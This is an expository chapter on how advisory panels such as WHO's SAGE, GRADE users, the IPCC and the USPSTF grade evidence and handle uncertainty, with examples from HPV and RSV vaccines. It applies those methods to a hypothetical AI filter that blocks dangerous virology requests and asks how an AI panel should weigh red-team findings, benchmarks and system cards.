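Once the protocol is in place, reviewers search for every relevant study, select those that meet the criteria and extract the data onto a standard form. The written criteria prevent cherry-picking, and documenting the search lets others repeat it. WHO usually commissions an outside team, which must have no conflicts of interest. For the HPV question, that team was Cochrane Response, part of an international network that specialises in systematic reviews. If a good recent review already exists, SAGE can use it or have it updated.

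Published studies can give a flattering picture because researchers and companies are more likely to publish results they like, so reviewers also look for unpublished data. SAGE accepts such data from manufacturers only with enough detail to judge the methods, and it will not issue a recommendation unless the data behind it are public. By contrast, most members of the EU's AI panel may vote on a warning without seeing the confidential documents.

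The reviewers next judge how far each study's design could have distorted its result. They use published checklists, which make it harder to excuse weaknesses in a study whose conclusion they share. For randomised trials, the checklist covers five possible sources of bias:

- the way the researchers assigned participants to groups
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing results
- the measurement of outcomes
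- selective reporting

Studies without random assignment need a longer checklist of seven items, because the people who received the treatment may already have differed from those who did not.

Much of the early evidence on single-dose HPV vaccination came from trials that had assigned women to two or three doses. Several analyses compared women who missed later doses with those who completed the course, and found that infection was rare in both groups. But women who miss appointments may differ in their risk of infection, so the analyses could not show that the single dose was responsible for the low infection rate. In 2019 SAGE, the World Health Organization's advisory group on immunization, decided that it needed trials designed to test a single dose.

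Trials cannot show everything a committee needs to know, such as how many cancers a programme will prevent over several decades. SAGE uses mathematical models for these questions, and a separate WHO committee checks the models' assumptions. That committee prefers to compare models from several groups, because one group's results may depend on a choice no other group would have made. It also asks SAGE to consult it before the modelling begins, when a badly framed question is still easy to fix.

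### From evidence to a decision

The evidence-to-decision framework is a form on which members record a judgement on each of the main considerations, from efficacy to cost and public acceptance. According to *SAGE Working Groups general information* (2020), the working group completes the form while it develops its proposals. Having to record each judgement discourages members from basing the whole decision on the criterion they know best, which for clinicians is likely to be the vaccine's efficacy. It also reveals considerations that might otherwise influence the result without appearing in the reasons.

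The table summarises the completed form for single-dose HPV vaccination.

| Criterion | Question | SAGE's judgement | Evidence on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | Is it a public health priority? | Yes | An estimated 604,000 cases of cervical cancer worldwide |
| Benefits | Are they large? | Yes | A trial found one dose more than 95 per cent effective |
| Harms | Are they small? | Yes | About 1.7 severe allergic reactions per million doses |
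| Certainty | How good is the evidence? | Moderate to high for effectiveness, high for safety | The trial, its longer follow-up and safety monitoring |
| Values | Do people care more about the benefits than the harms? | Yes | Many programmes reach over 80 per cent of their target group |
| Cost | Are the resources small? Is it cost-effective? | No to the first, yes to the second | High vaccine and delivery costs, and studies of other schedules |
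| Equity | What happens to health inequalities? | They shrink | About 90 per cent of cases occur in low- and middle-income countries |
| Acceptability | Will ministries and the target group accept it? | Yes | General acceptance, despite rumours in some places |
| Feasibility | Can countries do it? | Yes | 117 countries already use HPV vaccines |

SAGE judged that the required resources were not small, but still concluded that the desirable consequences "clearly outweigh" the undesirable ones, the most favourable of the form's five verdicts. No single criterion can block a recommendation, and the form gives no weights or formula for combining the criteria. Two committees could therefore agree on every row and still reach different recommendations, but a reader could see from their forms that they disagreed about how to weigh the criteria, not about the facts.

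A reader can also use the form to find weak points in the argument. The main trial enrolled girls and young women aged 15 to 20, but the main population in the question was aged 9 to 14. On cost, nobody had analysed a single-dose schedule for low- and middle-income countries. SAGE reasoned that one dose would be even more cost-effective than two because it would bring similar gains for less money. That follows only if one dose protects for about as long as two, and the long-term evidence has a lower rating on the form than the short-term evidence.

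Several rows contain evidence about HPV vaccination in general, which is little help in choosing the number of doses. The 117 countries show that vaccination is feasible, and a single dose would presumably be even easier. For acceptability, the form does cite a study from Tanzania on views about the number of doses. Girls generally preferred fewer injections, while most parents wanted whichever number worked best, and a few assumed that more doses meant more protection. The form's question about acceptability is answered by ticking a box, which doesn't record these differences.

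### The meeting, the decision and publication

A SAGE working group has two SAGE members and 10 to 12 outside specialists. As in national committees, the group only proposes and the full committee decides, which guards against a focus on one disease. WHO's *SAGE April 2022 meeting* (2022) lists a purpose, target outcome and questions for each session. An agenda like this helps keep the discussion on the decision members prepared for.

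Before the meeting, WHO publishes a summary of members' interests for public comment. But only SAGE members, WHO staff and invited experts attend the meeting's "open" sessions, and the members settle the recommendations in a closed session with WHO staff. Others can read the background papers and presentations afterwards.

SAGE does not normally vote. It looks for consensus, with at least two-thirds of the members present, and if it fails to reach one, it gathers more information and tries again at a later meeting. Minority opinions appear in the report only in exceptional cases. These rules stop a bare majority from imposing its view, but they put pressure on the last few doubters, and outsiders cannot tell whether members agreed willingly or reluctantly. Israel's committee votes when it needs to. According to Stein-Zamir and Rishpon, it has published full minutes since 2007, with each speaker's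 name, and this has not appeared to cause concern. Both authors belong to the committee, so their account is not independent, but more than a decade of practice suggests that named minutes are workable.

SAGE discussed HPV at its meeting of 4 to 7 April 2022. WHO's *One-dose Human Papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine offers solid protection against cervical cancer* (2022) announced the result on 11 April and described the protection from one dose as comparable to that from two. According to Health Policy Watch's *Single dose of HPV vaccine is enough to protect against cervical cancer*, the chair, Alejandro Cravioto, told journalists that one dose was enough for girls and women aged 9 to 20, but that women of 21 and over needed two, six months apart. SAGE also recommended a single dose for younger boys and men.

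A SAGE recommendation becomes WHO policy only after the Director-General approves it. If WHO disagrees with SAGE, the meeting report must record the disagreement. WHO staff then draft a position paper, which outside experts, national programme managers and manufacturers review. Manufacturers may correct the account of the evidence on their products, but WHO disregards any changes they propose to its position.

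The manual allows about six weeks for the full meeting report and about three months for the position paper, but both can take longer. WHO's *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, April 2022* (2022) came out after ten weeks, on 17 June, and the position paper, WHO's *Human papillomavirus vaccines* (2022), came out after eight months, on 16 December. The position paper on protecting infants from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections, also took about eight months. SAGE gave its advice in September 2024, and WHO (2025) published the paper at the end of May 2025.

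The need for a simpler schedule had become more obvious by the time the HPV paper appeared. WHO (2022) reported that coverage of the first dose had fallen by a quarter between 2019 and 2021, to 15 per cent. The paper called the single dose an "alternative, off-label" schedule, meaning that it went beyond the use regulators had approved. Countries could adopt it or keep their existing schedule.

Finally, WHO reassesses formal recommendations every two years, or earlier if needed. A fixed date counters inertia, because officials who have built a programme around a recommendation have little reason to reopen it. In the HPV case, SAGE named the trials it was waiting for in 2019. This was more useful than a date, because when several of those trials produced interim results in 2021, it was clear that it was time to look again.

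### What the written brief contains

An evidence brief has to let a busy official find the answer and a sceptical one check it. WHO's published HPV form makes the answer easier to check than to find.

It opens with the question, including the population, the vaccines and the comparison. The question also describes the proposed schedule as "permissive". This word matters to a ministry because it means that countries may use one dose but need not.

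The findings are in an annex. A summary-of-findings table normally has a row for each outcome, with the number of studies, the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. The one in the annex compares a single dose with no vaccine and covers HPV infection and antibodies. Cancer comes first in the list of outcomes at the top of the form, but it takes many years to develop, so SAGE had to rely on earlier signs of protection. A good brief would explain that substitution next to the table, because an official could otherwise take "95 per cent effective" to mean that the trial had counted cancers.

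The form has boxes for certainty, from "very low" to "high", which reviewers fill in under the GRADE rules. SAGE ticked both "moderate" and "high" for effectiveness. According to a note, "high" refers to the short-term trial results and "moderate" to the long-term follow-up. The note is more informative than either tick, since an official may well care more about protection at age 30 than at 17.

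On the form, members can recommend the intervention, recommend the comparison or reject both. They can also suggest the intervention only within rigorous research, only with targeted monitoring, or only for particular places or groups. These middle options are valuable when a government has to act before the evidence is complete, because they let it gather evidence while it acts. But the form has no box for abstention and does not list the two-dose schedule as an option.

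The form has no space for dissent either; a minority opinion would appear in the separate meeting report. For research gaps, monitoring and even the wording of the recommendation, the form refers readers to the position paper. An official who read only the form would learn that SAGE recommended a single dose, but not that women over 20 needed two. Putting the exact recommendation, the main objection and the most important unanswered question on the first page would fix most of this with little extra work.

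### Rapid and living reviews

A systematic review takes several months to a year. When a new disease is spreading, or a vaccine is in short supply during an outbreak, WHO uses one of two faster procedures.

| | Formal recommendation | Rapid advice | Emergency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 to 8 months | 1 week to 3 months | Hours to days |
| Evidence available | Adequate | Considerable limitations | Very little or none |
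| Method | All the standard steps | Any step may change to save time | As much evidence as time allows, without GRADE |
| SAGE's part | Recommends at a regular meeting | Recommends, usually at a regular or special meeting | None, or checks WHO staff's draft |
| Reassessment | Every 2 years | Every 3 months | Continuously |

Rapid advice usually relies on a rapid review, which simplifies or omits some steps of a systematic review. The term has no standard definition, so readers need to know which steps the reviewers cut to judge how much accuracy they gave up. A narrower search can miss studies, and those may well be the obscure ones or the ones with disappointing results. If only one person screens the studies, nobody catches that person's mistakes. Skipping the quality checks is probably worse, because a badly biased study then counts as much as a sound one. Writing a short protocol takes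 perhaps a day and protects against several of these problems, so it should be among the last steps to be cut.

SAGE normally avoids preprints, which are papers that no journal has yet reviewed, but it used them during the COVID-19 pandemic because waiting for publication would have made the advice useless. Advice produced in a few days from early data is riskier, and without a later review it could easily become settled policy, so WHO limits how long it lasts. WHO labels rapid and emergency guidance as such, sets an early date for reassessment and puts the guidance before SAGE at its next regular meeting. By then SAGE expects a systematic assessment of the evidence, and it can replace the temporary advice with a formal recommendation or keep it temporary.

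In a living review, the reviewers complete a systematic review once and then add relevant studies as they appear, so the committee does not have to start again each time. SAGE used this method for COVID-19 vaccines, when new products and results were arriving faster than ordinary reviews could cover them. It suits questions on which the evidence is uncertain, new research comes quickly and a new result could change the decision. The first version still takes as long as any other review, and somebody has to pay a team to keep it up to date. The committee must also decide how much new evidence justifies new advice, because ministries would struggle to run a programme if the recommendation changed after every study, but constant updating would have little point if the committee waited for certainty.

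## How is the strength of the evidence graded?

Health panels mostly grade evidence with GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people who saw shortcomings in existing grading systems, and more than 120 organisations now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty is how sure they are that the true effect lies in a particular range or on one side of a threshold, for example that a vaccine prevents at least half of hospital admissions.

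### The starting level and the reasons to change it

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, because random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Observational studies start at low, because statistical adjustment may miss some of the differences between the groups. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain both rules in *Core GRADE 4*, part of a series on a simplified version of the system. Some reviewers instead start all evidence at high because they use ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist that already penalises observational studies for differences between the groups. *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest*, a review of two heart drugs, does this. Both approaches should lead to the same final rating.

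Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one level for each and by two if the problem is very serious:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies may have distorted the results.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies give different answers and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the people, treatment, comparison or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
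- **Imprecision:** the studies recorded so few events that the plausible range includes effects that would lead to different decisions.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or sponsors have probably held back unfavourable results.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence for three reasons, provided the studies are otherwise sound. The first is a large effect. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, reviewers consider raising the rating by one level, and if it changes the risk fivefold, by two. Hidden differences between groups rarely produce effects that big. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Guyatt and colleagues consider that enough to raise the rating by one level.

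Another reason is a dose-response gradient, in which more treatment produces a larger effect. Such a gradient can be misleading. For example, several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause turned out to be smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

Finally, reviewers can raise the rating if any remaining bias would have worked against the result. The simplified version doesn't list this as a separate reason to raise the rating, but its users still consider the direction of bias before they lower one. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were taking it and would have been inclined to blame it for their symptoms. Patients on the drug still had no more side effects than the others, so the lack of blinding did not weaken the evidence that the drug was safe.

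### Grading one finding

In June 2024, ACIP, the American vaccine committee, considered whether everyone aged 75 and over should receive a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CDC, the US public health agency, graded the evidence on two vaccines, GSK's and Pfizer's. One outcome it assessed was RSV illness severe enough to need oxygen or other help with breathing.

Each company had run one large randomised trial. In GSK's, 1 of 12,469 vaccinated people became this ill, compared with 5 of 12,498 on placebo. In Pfizer's, it was 1 of 18,050 vaccinated people and 1 of 18,074 on placebo. Together the trials suggested that the vaccines prevented about 63 per cent of severe cases. The rating then fell in three steps.

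| Step | Finding | Rating after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The evidence came from randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Not serious | High |
| Indirectness | The question concerned people aged 75 and over, but the trials included people from 60 | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The true effect could plausibly be anything from 93 per cent fewer cases to 89 per cent more | Low |
| Inconsistency | Estimated efficacy was 76 per cent in one trial and about zero in the other | Very low |

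The last step is open to question. Pfizer's trial had only one case in each group, so its estimate of zero could easily be due to chance. Lowering the rating for both imprecision and inconsistency arguably counts the shortage of cases twice, and another team could reasonably have left the rating at low.

The same two trials provided high-certainty evidence on a milder outcome, RSV disease of the lower airways. Among people aged 75 and over, 9 in the vaccinated groups and 36 in the placebo groups developed it. The estimated efficacy was 69 per cent (plausible range 37 to 85 per cent). Each grade therefore applies to the evidence on one outcome. An official told only that the vaccines had "high-quality evidence" would not know that the evidence was very weak for an outcome that matters more to patients.

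Evidence of a real danger can also be graded very low. Two vaccinated people in Pfizer's trial developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, or a variant of it, and nobody on placebo did. CDC lowered its rating of the evidence on this group of disorders once for indirectness and twice for imprecision, and concluded that the vaccines might increase them but that the evidence was very uncertain. *Updated Evidence for Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Vaccines for 2025-2026* later reported 18.2 extra cases of the syndrome per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine in older adults. At that rate, a trial with about 18,600 vaccinated people would produce an average of a third of one extra case, so this trial was too small to settle the question. A panel that reports very low certainty about a rare harm should probably also say how large a study would need to be to detect it.

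### Strong and conditional recommendations

After rating the evidence, a panel decides separately how strong its recommendation should be. The recommendation can be for or against an option, and either strong or conditional (also called weak). *Core GRADE 7* (2025) reserves strong recommendations for cases in which the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. A strong recommendation might mean that all patients should have a treatment, while a conditional one might mean that most patients probably should, but some may reasonably decline.

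Older grading systems often merged the strength of the evidence with the strength of the recommendation. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of why this causes trouble. High-quality trials showed that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extended the lives of people with one type of advanced lung cancer by a few months on average. But chemotherapy is unpleasant and has side effects, and patients differ in how they weigh these against the extra months. A panel could therefore be sure of the effect and still make only a conditional recommendation. A panel can also make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, but this needs special justification.

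Grading the evidence separately from the recommendation would be useful for the virus filter. A panel might be very sure that the filter blocks most harmful requests, but recommend it only conditionally because it also blocks vaccine researchers. If the panel published a single combined grade, the developer could criticize the testing when the disagreement was about blocking researchers.

### Do independent raters agree?

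The rules are useful only if people who apply them to the same evidence usually reach similar grades. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. The members agreed no better than the students when they relied on general impressions, which is a good argument for having rules.

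Other results are less favourable. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, two reviewers independently graded 51 outcomes. Their agreement was 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed well on consistency (0.84) but hardly at all on precision (0.18), although precision sounds like the most mathematical of the judgements. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) ran a similar test on three reviews. Their raters were experienced, but agreement was again only poor to moderate.

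Training may explain part of the gap, since everyone in the more favourable study had completed two exercises first. Several of its authors also helped develop GRADE, so an independent repetition would be reassuring. Some disagreement seems unavoidable because the rules leave room for choice. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews with different thresholds for calling a study biased overall. The first required one serious flaw, the second two and the third three. They admit that nobody knows how often a flaw distorts a result.

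In Mustafa and colleagues' study, using four raters raised reliability to 0.84 for students and 0.79 for members, but letting pairs discuss their ratings and submit a joint one brought no improvement. A secretariat should therefore collect grades separately before the meeting. Arienti (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, reports that assessors needed a median of about three to eight hours to grade each set of linked treatment comparisons. Grading is therefore a small part of a review that lasts months, but a serious burden for a panel that has only a few days.

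### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, grades evidence differently because nobody can run a randomised trial on the global climate. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. It then uses both judgements to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. It sets no starting level for each type of study and has no formula for combining the two judgements.

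Authors rate confidence separately from probability. When they can estimate a probability and their confidence is high enough, they express the probability on a second scale with fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

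A few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for a probability of 95 per cent or more, fall between the main ones. The IPCC used that term in 2013 for its finding that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century.

The IPCC's approach handles physics, computer models and historical records more easily than GRADE does, because it doesn't have to rank them against trials. It is also harder to check, because "medium confidence" gives a reader much less to dispute than CDC's grade, where the reader can follow and challenge each step down. Agreement among the experts can also mislead if they all rely on the same models or data.

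Using both systems at once could cause confusion. When CDC wrote that the RSV vaccines "likely" reduce illness that needs medical attention, "likely" meant moderate certainty. In an IPCC report, it would mean a probability of at least 66 per cent.

### How readers understand the words

Even a consistent scale may fail if readers interpret its terms in their own way. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers' answers were generally closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. Showing them the official scale did little to help.

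Budescu's group then tried to reduce this misreading by printing the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In a 2012 American study, readers' views on climate change affected how they understood the words, but the numbers brought their answers closer to the intended meaning whatever their views. A 2014 study found much the same pattern in all 24 countries and 17 languages it covered. Printing the range reduced the misreading but did not eliminate it.

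The participants were members of the public, and officials who read such reports every week may do better. But adding a number is easy, and a minister deciding on the virus filter probably reads these reports more like a member of the public than like a panel member. The main danger is false precision, which the IPCC limits by giving probabilities mostly for findings in which it has high confidence. An AI panel could adopt the same rule.

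### What kind of evidence is there about AI?

Suppose the panel wants to know how much the virus filter reduces the chance that an untrained person grows a dangerous virus. A randomized trial could give some novices the filtered model and others the unfiltered one, then compare what they managed to do in a laboratory. Under GRADE, evidence from this trial would start at high certainty. But such trials are slow, expensive and rare, and nobody would let novices work with the dangerous virus itself, so the panel would mostly have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

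A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for a model. Running the same questions with and without the filter is a well-controlled experiment, and the panel could reasonably start the evidence at high certainty for the question of which questions the model answers. But the panel is interested in what people do with the answers. A single score, such as 80 per cent on a virology test, has no natural starting grade, because it measures a property of the model without a comparison. GRADE can still be extended to such scores, since the GRADE Working Group defines certainty for measures of accuracy as well as for effects.

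Red-team findings come from testers who try to make the model misbehave. They resemble case reports, which are normally rated as very low-certainty evidence because they have no comparison group. There is an exception for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel. Because bowels very rarely perforate on their own, the study provided high-certainty evidence without a control group. Similarly, if a tester gets past the filter and obtains working instructions, the panel can be sure that the filter can fail. To estimate how often it fails, the panel would need a much larger and more representative set of attempts.

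A system card is a developer's report on its own tests of a model. The panel should grade each test separately instead of the document as a whole, because some of the tests may be excellent. Publication bias is the obvious concern. When researchers compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator with journal publications, they found that companies had published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published as if they were positive. The researchers could discover this only because the trials had been registered. An AI panel would need a similar list of the tests a developer had planned to tell which were missing from the card.

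Incident reports would start with a grade of low and usually drop to very low. They can show that something has happened, but the panel cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many people used the model and how many incidents went unreported. A low grade is no reason to ignore them, because they may be the first sign of a problem that nobody was testing for, as the two cases of nerve disease were in the RSV trial.

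Forecasts and expert surveys fit GRADE worst, because a forecast concerns something that has not happened and a survey records what people believe. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of medical recommendations labelled "expert opinion", most of which rested on indirect evidence that the medical panels had not named. The panel should therefore ask the experts what they are relying on and grade that. The IPCC's scales suit the rest better, because a survey can show how far experts agree and a forecast can be expressed as a probability. But strong agreement on limited evidence should not be rated as high confidence, and a forecaster's good record on ordinary events may be a poor guide to their accuracy about a catastrophe that has never occurred.

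### Why indirectness keeps coming back

Nearly all this evidence differs in some way from the panel's question. The testers are often experts, whereas the worry is about novices. The study may have used an older model. It may have compared the model's help with no help at all, although a novice could also use a search engine. It may have measured a test score or graded a written plan instead of testing whether anyone could make a virus. Guyatt and colleagues regard such substitute outcomes as the greatest concern.

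Medicine has had to judge old evidence after its target changed. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19, and WHO recommended them. Then the omicron variant arrived with a different spike protein, the part of the virus that the drugs target. Laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised this variant much less well. There were no new trials, but WHO's panel decided that the old ones had become "very indirect" evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. An AI advisory panel would face this problem routinely, because developers replace their models so often.

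Reviewers using GRADE don't normally lower a rating just because patients in the trials were somewhat older or sicker than those in the review question, since the relative effect of a medical treatment seldom changes much between such groups. Copying this practice for AI would be risky, because nobody has shown that effects are similarly stable across successive models, and new models are built to do more.

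If an older model gave novices dangerous help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably does too, but a finding that the older model gave no useful help is weak evidence about the successor. The panel could therefore lower the rating more for outdated evidence of safety than for outdated evidence of danger, by the same reasoning that applied to primaquine. It would first have to check that the developer had not improved the safeguards.

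### Does grading by study design undervalue engineering?

Engineers rarely run randomised trials. They trust a bridge because they understand steel and have calculated the loads. Critics can fairly object that a system where trials start with a high rating, and calculation and knowledge of mechanisms have no obvious place, would rate some of the best evidence about software as weak. If the filter reads only English, for example, an engineer can see that from its design, and a trial would add nothing.

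Defenders of GRADE can reply that it does not demand trials where the answer is already plain. Guyatt and colleagues give the examples of insulin for diabetic emergencies and dialysis for terminal kidney failure. Patients did so badly before these treatments and so much better afterwards that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile. The COVID-19 antibodies show that laboratory evidence about a mechanism can outweigh earlier trials. But Guyatt and colleagues consider reasoning from mechanisms less secure than direct evidence. Early in the pandemic, indirect evidence led to what they call misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin.

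The objection seems right about the parts of an AI system that engineers fully understand, such as how messages are routed to the filter. It is weaker for the model itself, because its developers did not write its behaviour line by line and cannot yet reliably predict it from the model's internal structure. It is weaker still for what a determined person will do with the answers. A panel could accept a design analysis as high-certainty evidence about the parts engineers fully understand, and insist on tests for the model's behaviour and for what people do with its answers.

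### Proposals for AI evidence

Two proposals from 2026 begin to sort AI evidence into types. One of them, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), sets separate quality checks for each type of evidence used in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a benchmark comparison, reviewers ask whether the comparison is fair, the tests on both sides have the same scope and the difference is statistically significant. For a mathematical model of risk, they check how openly its assumptions are stated, how well it matches real data and how much its results change when the inputs do. These checks overlap substantially with those for risk of bias, indirectness and imprecision, and they fit AI evidence better than a checklist written for drug trials. A panel would still need rules for turning the answers into a grade.

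The *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) is about setting red lines for the behaviour of AI models. Its appendix classifies ten types of evidence and matches them where possible to levels used in medicine. Systematic reviews rank highest, followed by controlled experiments, correlations, individual cases and expert judgement. The other five types, which include reasoning from cause to effect, analogy and first-hand experience, have no level. Much of the argument about AI risk relies on these types, so a medical hierarchy cannot simply be carried over. The ranking is also cruder than GRADE, which can place a badly run trial below a good observational study.

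Neither proposal has been tested for agreement between raters nearly as much as GRADE has. Before adopting one, a panel could run a version of Mustafa and colleagues' test by having several evaluators separately grade the evidence in the same red-team reports and system cards, first by intuition and then by the new rules. The test would take a few days and would show whether evaluators agree more when they use the rules.

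## What does a body say when the evidence is insufficient?

A panel that has graded its evidence low or very low still has to decide what to tell the government. It may advise against the option, recommend it with conditions, limit it to research or leave the choice to the people affected. It may also abstain, fail to agree or never take up the question. Officials can easily confuse these outcomes because none of them is a clear yes. The table applies them to a developer that wants to release its model without the virus filter.

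| Outcome | What the panel has concluded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation against | The harms outweigh the benefits, or there is no benefit | The government should not allow the release |
| Conditional recommendation | One choice is probably better, but not in every case | The government should usually allow it, except for models that can operate laboratory equipment |
| Only in research | The option is promising, but the evidence does not justify general use | Approved testers may use the unfiltered model in a controlled study |
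| Individual decision | The right choice depends on what each user values | Each research institute should decide for its own staff |
| Insufficient evidence | The panel cannot tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms | The panel neither supports nor opposes the release, and lists the missing tests |
| Split vote | Members disagree | Eleven members would allow the release and nine would not |
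| Silence | Nothing | The panel has not examined the model |

A recommendation against something also needs evidence. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, give the example of scanning healthy people from head to toe for cancer. Nobody knows whether the scans save lives, but they certainly produce false alarms, which lead to anxiety and invasive tests. A panel can therefore advise against them despite the uncertainty. If the harms were as uncertain as the benefit, it would have no grounds to advise for or against them.

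A split vote and insufficient evidence call for different responses. Members may agree on how often the filter fails but disagree about how much inconvenience to vaccine researchers is acceptable. An official who mistook this for a gap in the evidence might pay for more tests, which would not resolve the disagreement.

### The I statement

The best-known form of abstention is the "I statement" issued by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of volunteer experts that advises primary care doctors on screening, counselling and preventive drugs for people without symptoms. The Task Force gives an A or B to services it recommends, a C to those that doctors should offer selectively and a D to those it recommends against. It issues an I statement when it concludes that the "current evidence is insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms" because the evidence is lacking,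 of poor quality or conflicting.

An I statement is about the balance of benefits and harms, so a service can have some proven benefits and still receive one. In its review of screening for cognitive impairment, the Task Force had adequate evidence that some treatments improved some measures. But it had little evidence that patients would notice the improvement, and no data on whether screening helped them and their families make decisions.

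USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation* sets out the tests that lead to an I statement. Ideally, a trial would compare deaths among people who were offered screening with deaths among people who were not. Such trials are rare, so members usually have to build a chain of evidence on whether the test finds the disease, whether early treatment helps, and what harm the testing and treatment do. They judge the studies on each question much as GRADE reviewers would, by their design, quality, precision, consistency and relevance to ordinary American primary care. They also consider other support for the conclusion, such as a known biological mechanism.

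Members then rate the evidence on each question as convincing, adequate or inadequate. A clear gap anywhere in the chain makes the overall certainty low, and low certainty leads to an I statement however large the benefit might be. If certainty is moderate or high, the grade depends on the size of the net benefit.

A chain of this kind would suit the virus filter. The panel would ask whether the unfiltered model gives correct instructions, whether novices can follow them, and whether those novices succeed more often than novices with a search engine. Benchmarks mostly address the first question. If nobody had studied the second, even an excellent benchmark would not be enough for a grade.

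The Task Force accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because its patients are healthy and it does not want to make them worse off. It can also infer a minimum level of harm without direct studies. For example, an imperfect test for a rare disease will produce false alarms, and some of the people who receive them will have unnecessary invasive follow-up. A D grade is therefore easier to reach than an A grade. Before it reviews a particular model, an AI panel should decide whether to treat evidence of harm in the same way.

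Any recommendation needs the votes of two-thirds of the current members. The Task Force publishes no minority reports and does not record how many members voted each way, so readers cannot tell how far the members agreed, as with SAGE.

### What doctors get instead of a recommendation

The Task Force used to call its abstention an "I recommendation" and say that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against routine use. Doctors pointed out that this was not a recommendation. In 2009, Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues, writing for the Task Force, reported that some had called it "useless" or even "worse than useless". In focus groups, primary care providers often asked what they should do with the patient in front of them.

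At a workshop in 2005, the Task Force considered adding a hint for or against the service, which it called "nuancing the I". It rejected the idea because doctors might then routinely offer services without at least moderate certainty that they did more good than harm. Instead, it renamed the abstention a "statement" and decided to give doctors information on four subjects:

- how much suffering the service could prevent
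- how much harm the service could do
- what it costs, including the doctor's and patient's time
- what other doctors currently do

Petitti and colleagues show that this information can lead to different decisions under the same I statement. A doctor might measure teenagers' blood pressure, because it takes little effort at a routine check-up and could prompt a better diet. The same doctor might decide against CT scans for lung cancer, even for a smoker, because the scans often find suspicious spots that turn out to be harmless, and the follow-up can be invasive.

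The Task Force does not combine the four subjects into a verdict. Like a graded recommendation, the I statement comes with an explanation of the reasoning, a one-page summary for doctors and a fact sheet for the public. If a doctor offers the service, the Task Force wants the patient to understand the uncertainty.

This seems a good model for officials, who also have to act when the panel cannot advise them. For the virus filter, the four subjects would be how many people an outbreak could harm, what research the filter would block, what the filter would cost the developer and what safeguards rival developers use. The last needs some care, because common practice among a few competing companies may be a poor guide to what is safe.

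### From an I statement to a grade

I statements are common, even on screening that concerns most adults or children. Their share depends on how one counts them, because a single topic can have several grades. In 2021, the Task Force gave chlamydia screening a B for sexually active women aged 24 and under and for older women at increased risk, but an I for men. The National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) lists such topics and the exact group to which each I applies.

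The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires the Task Force to report to Congress every year on evidence gaps and which of them deserve priority. The fourteenth report, USPSTF's *High-Priority Evidence Gaps Across the Lifespan, in All Communities* (2024), included gaps in preventing child maltreatment and screening for speech delay. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also lists the I statements for researchers, according to USPSTF's *Identifying Evidence Gaps* (2021).

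An archived version of that list, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, describes the missing studies in some detail. The entry on screening women for a swollen main artery in the abdomen specifies trials or registry data on when surgeons should repair the artery, because it may rupture at a smaller size in women than in men. A researcher could start designing a study from that entry, but not from a general call for "more research".

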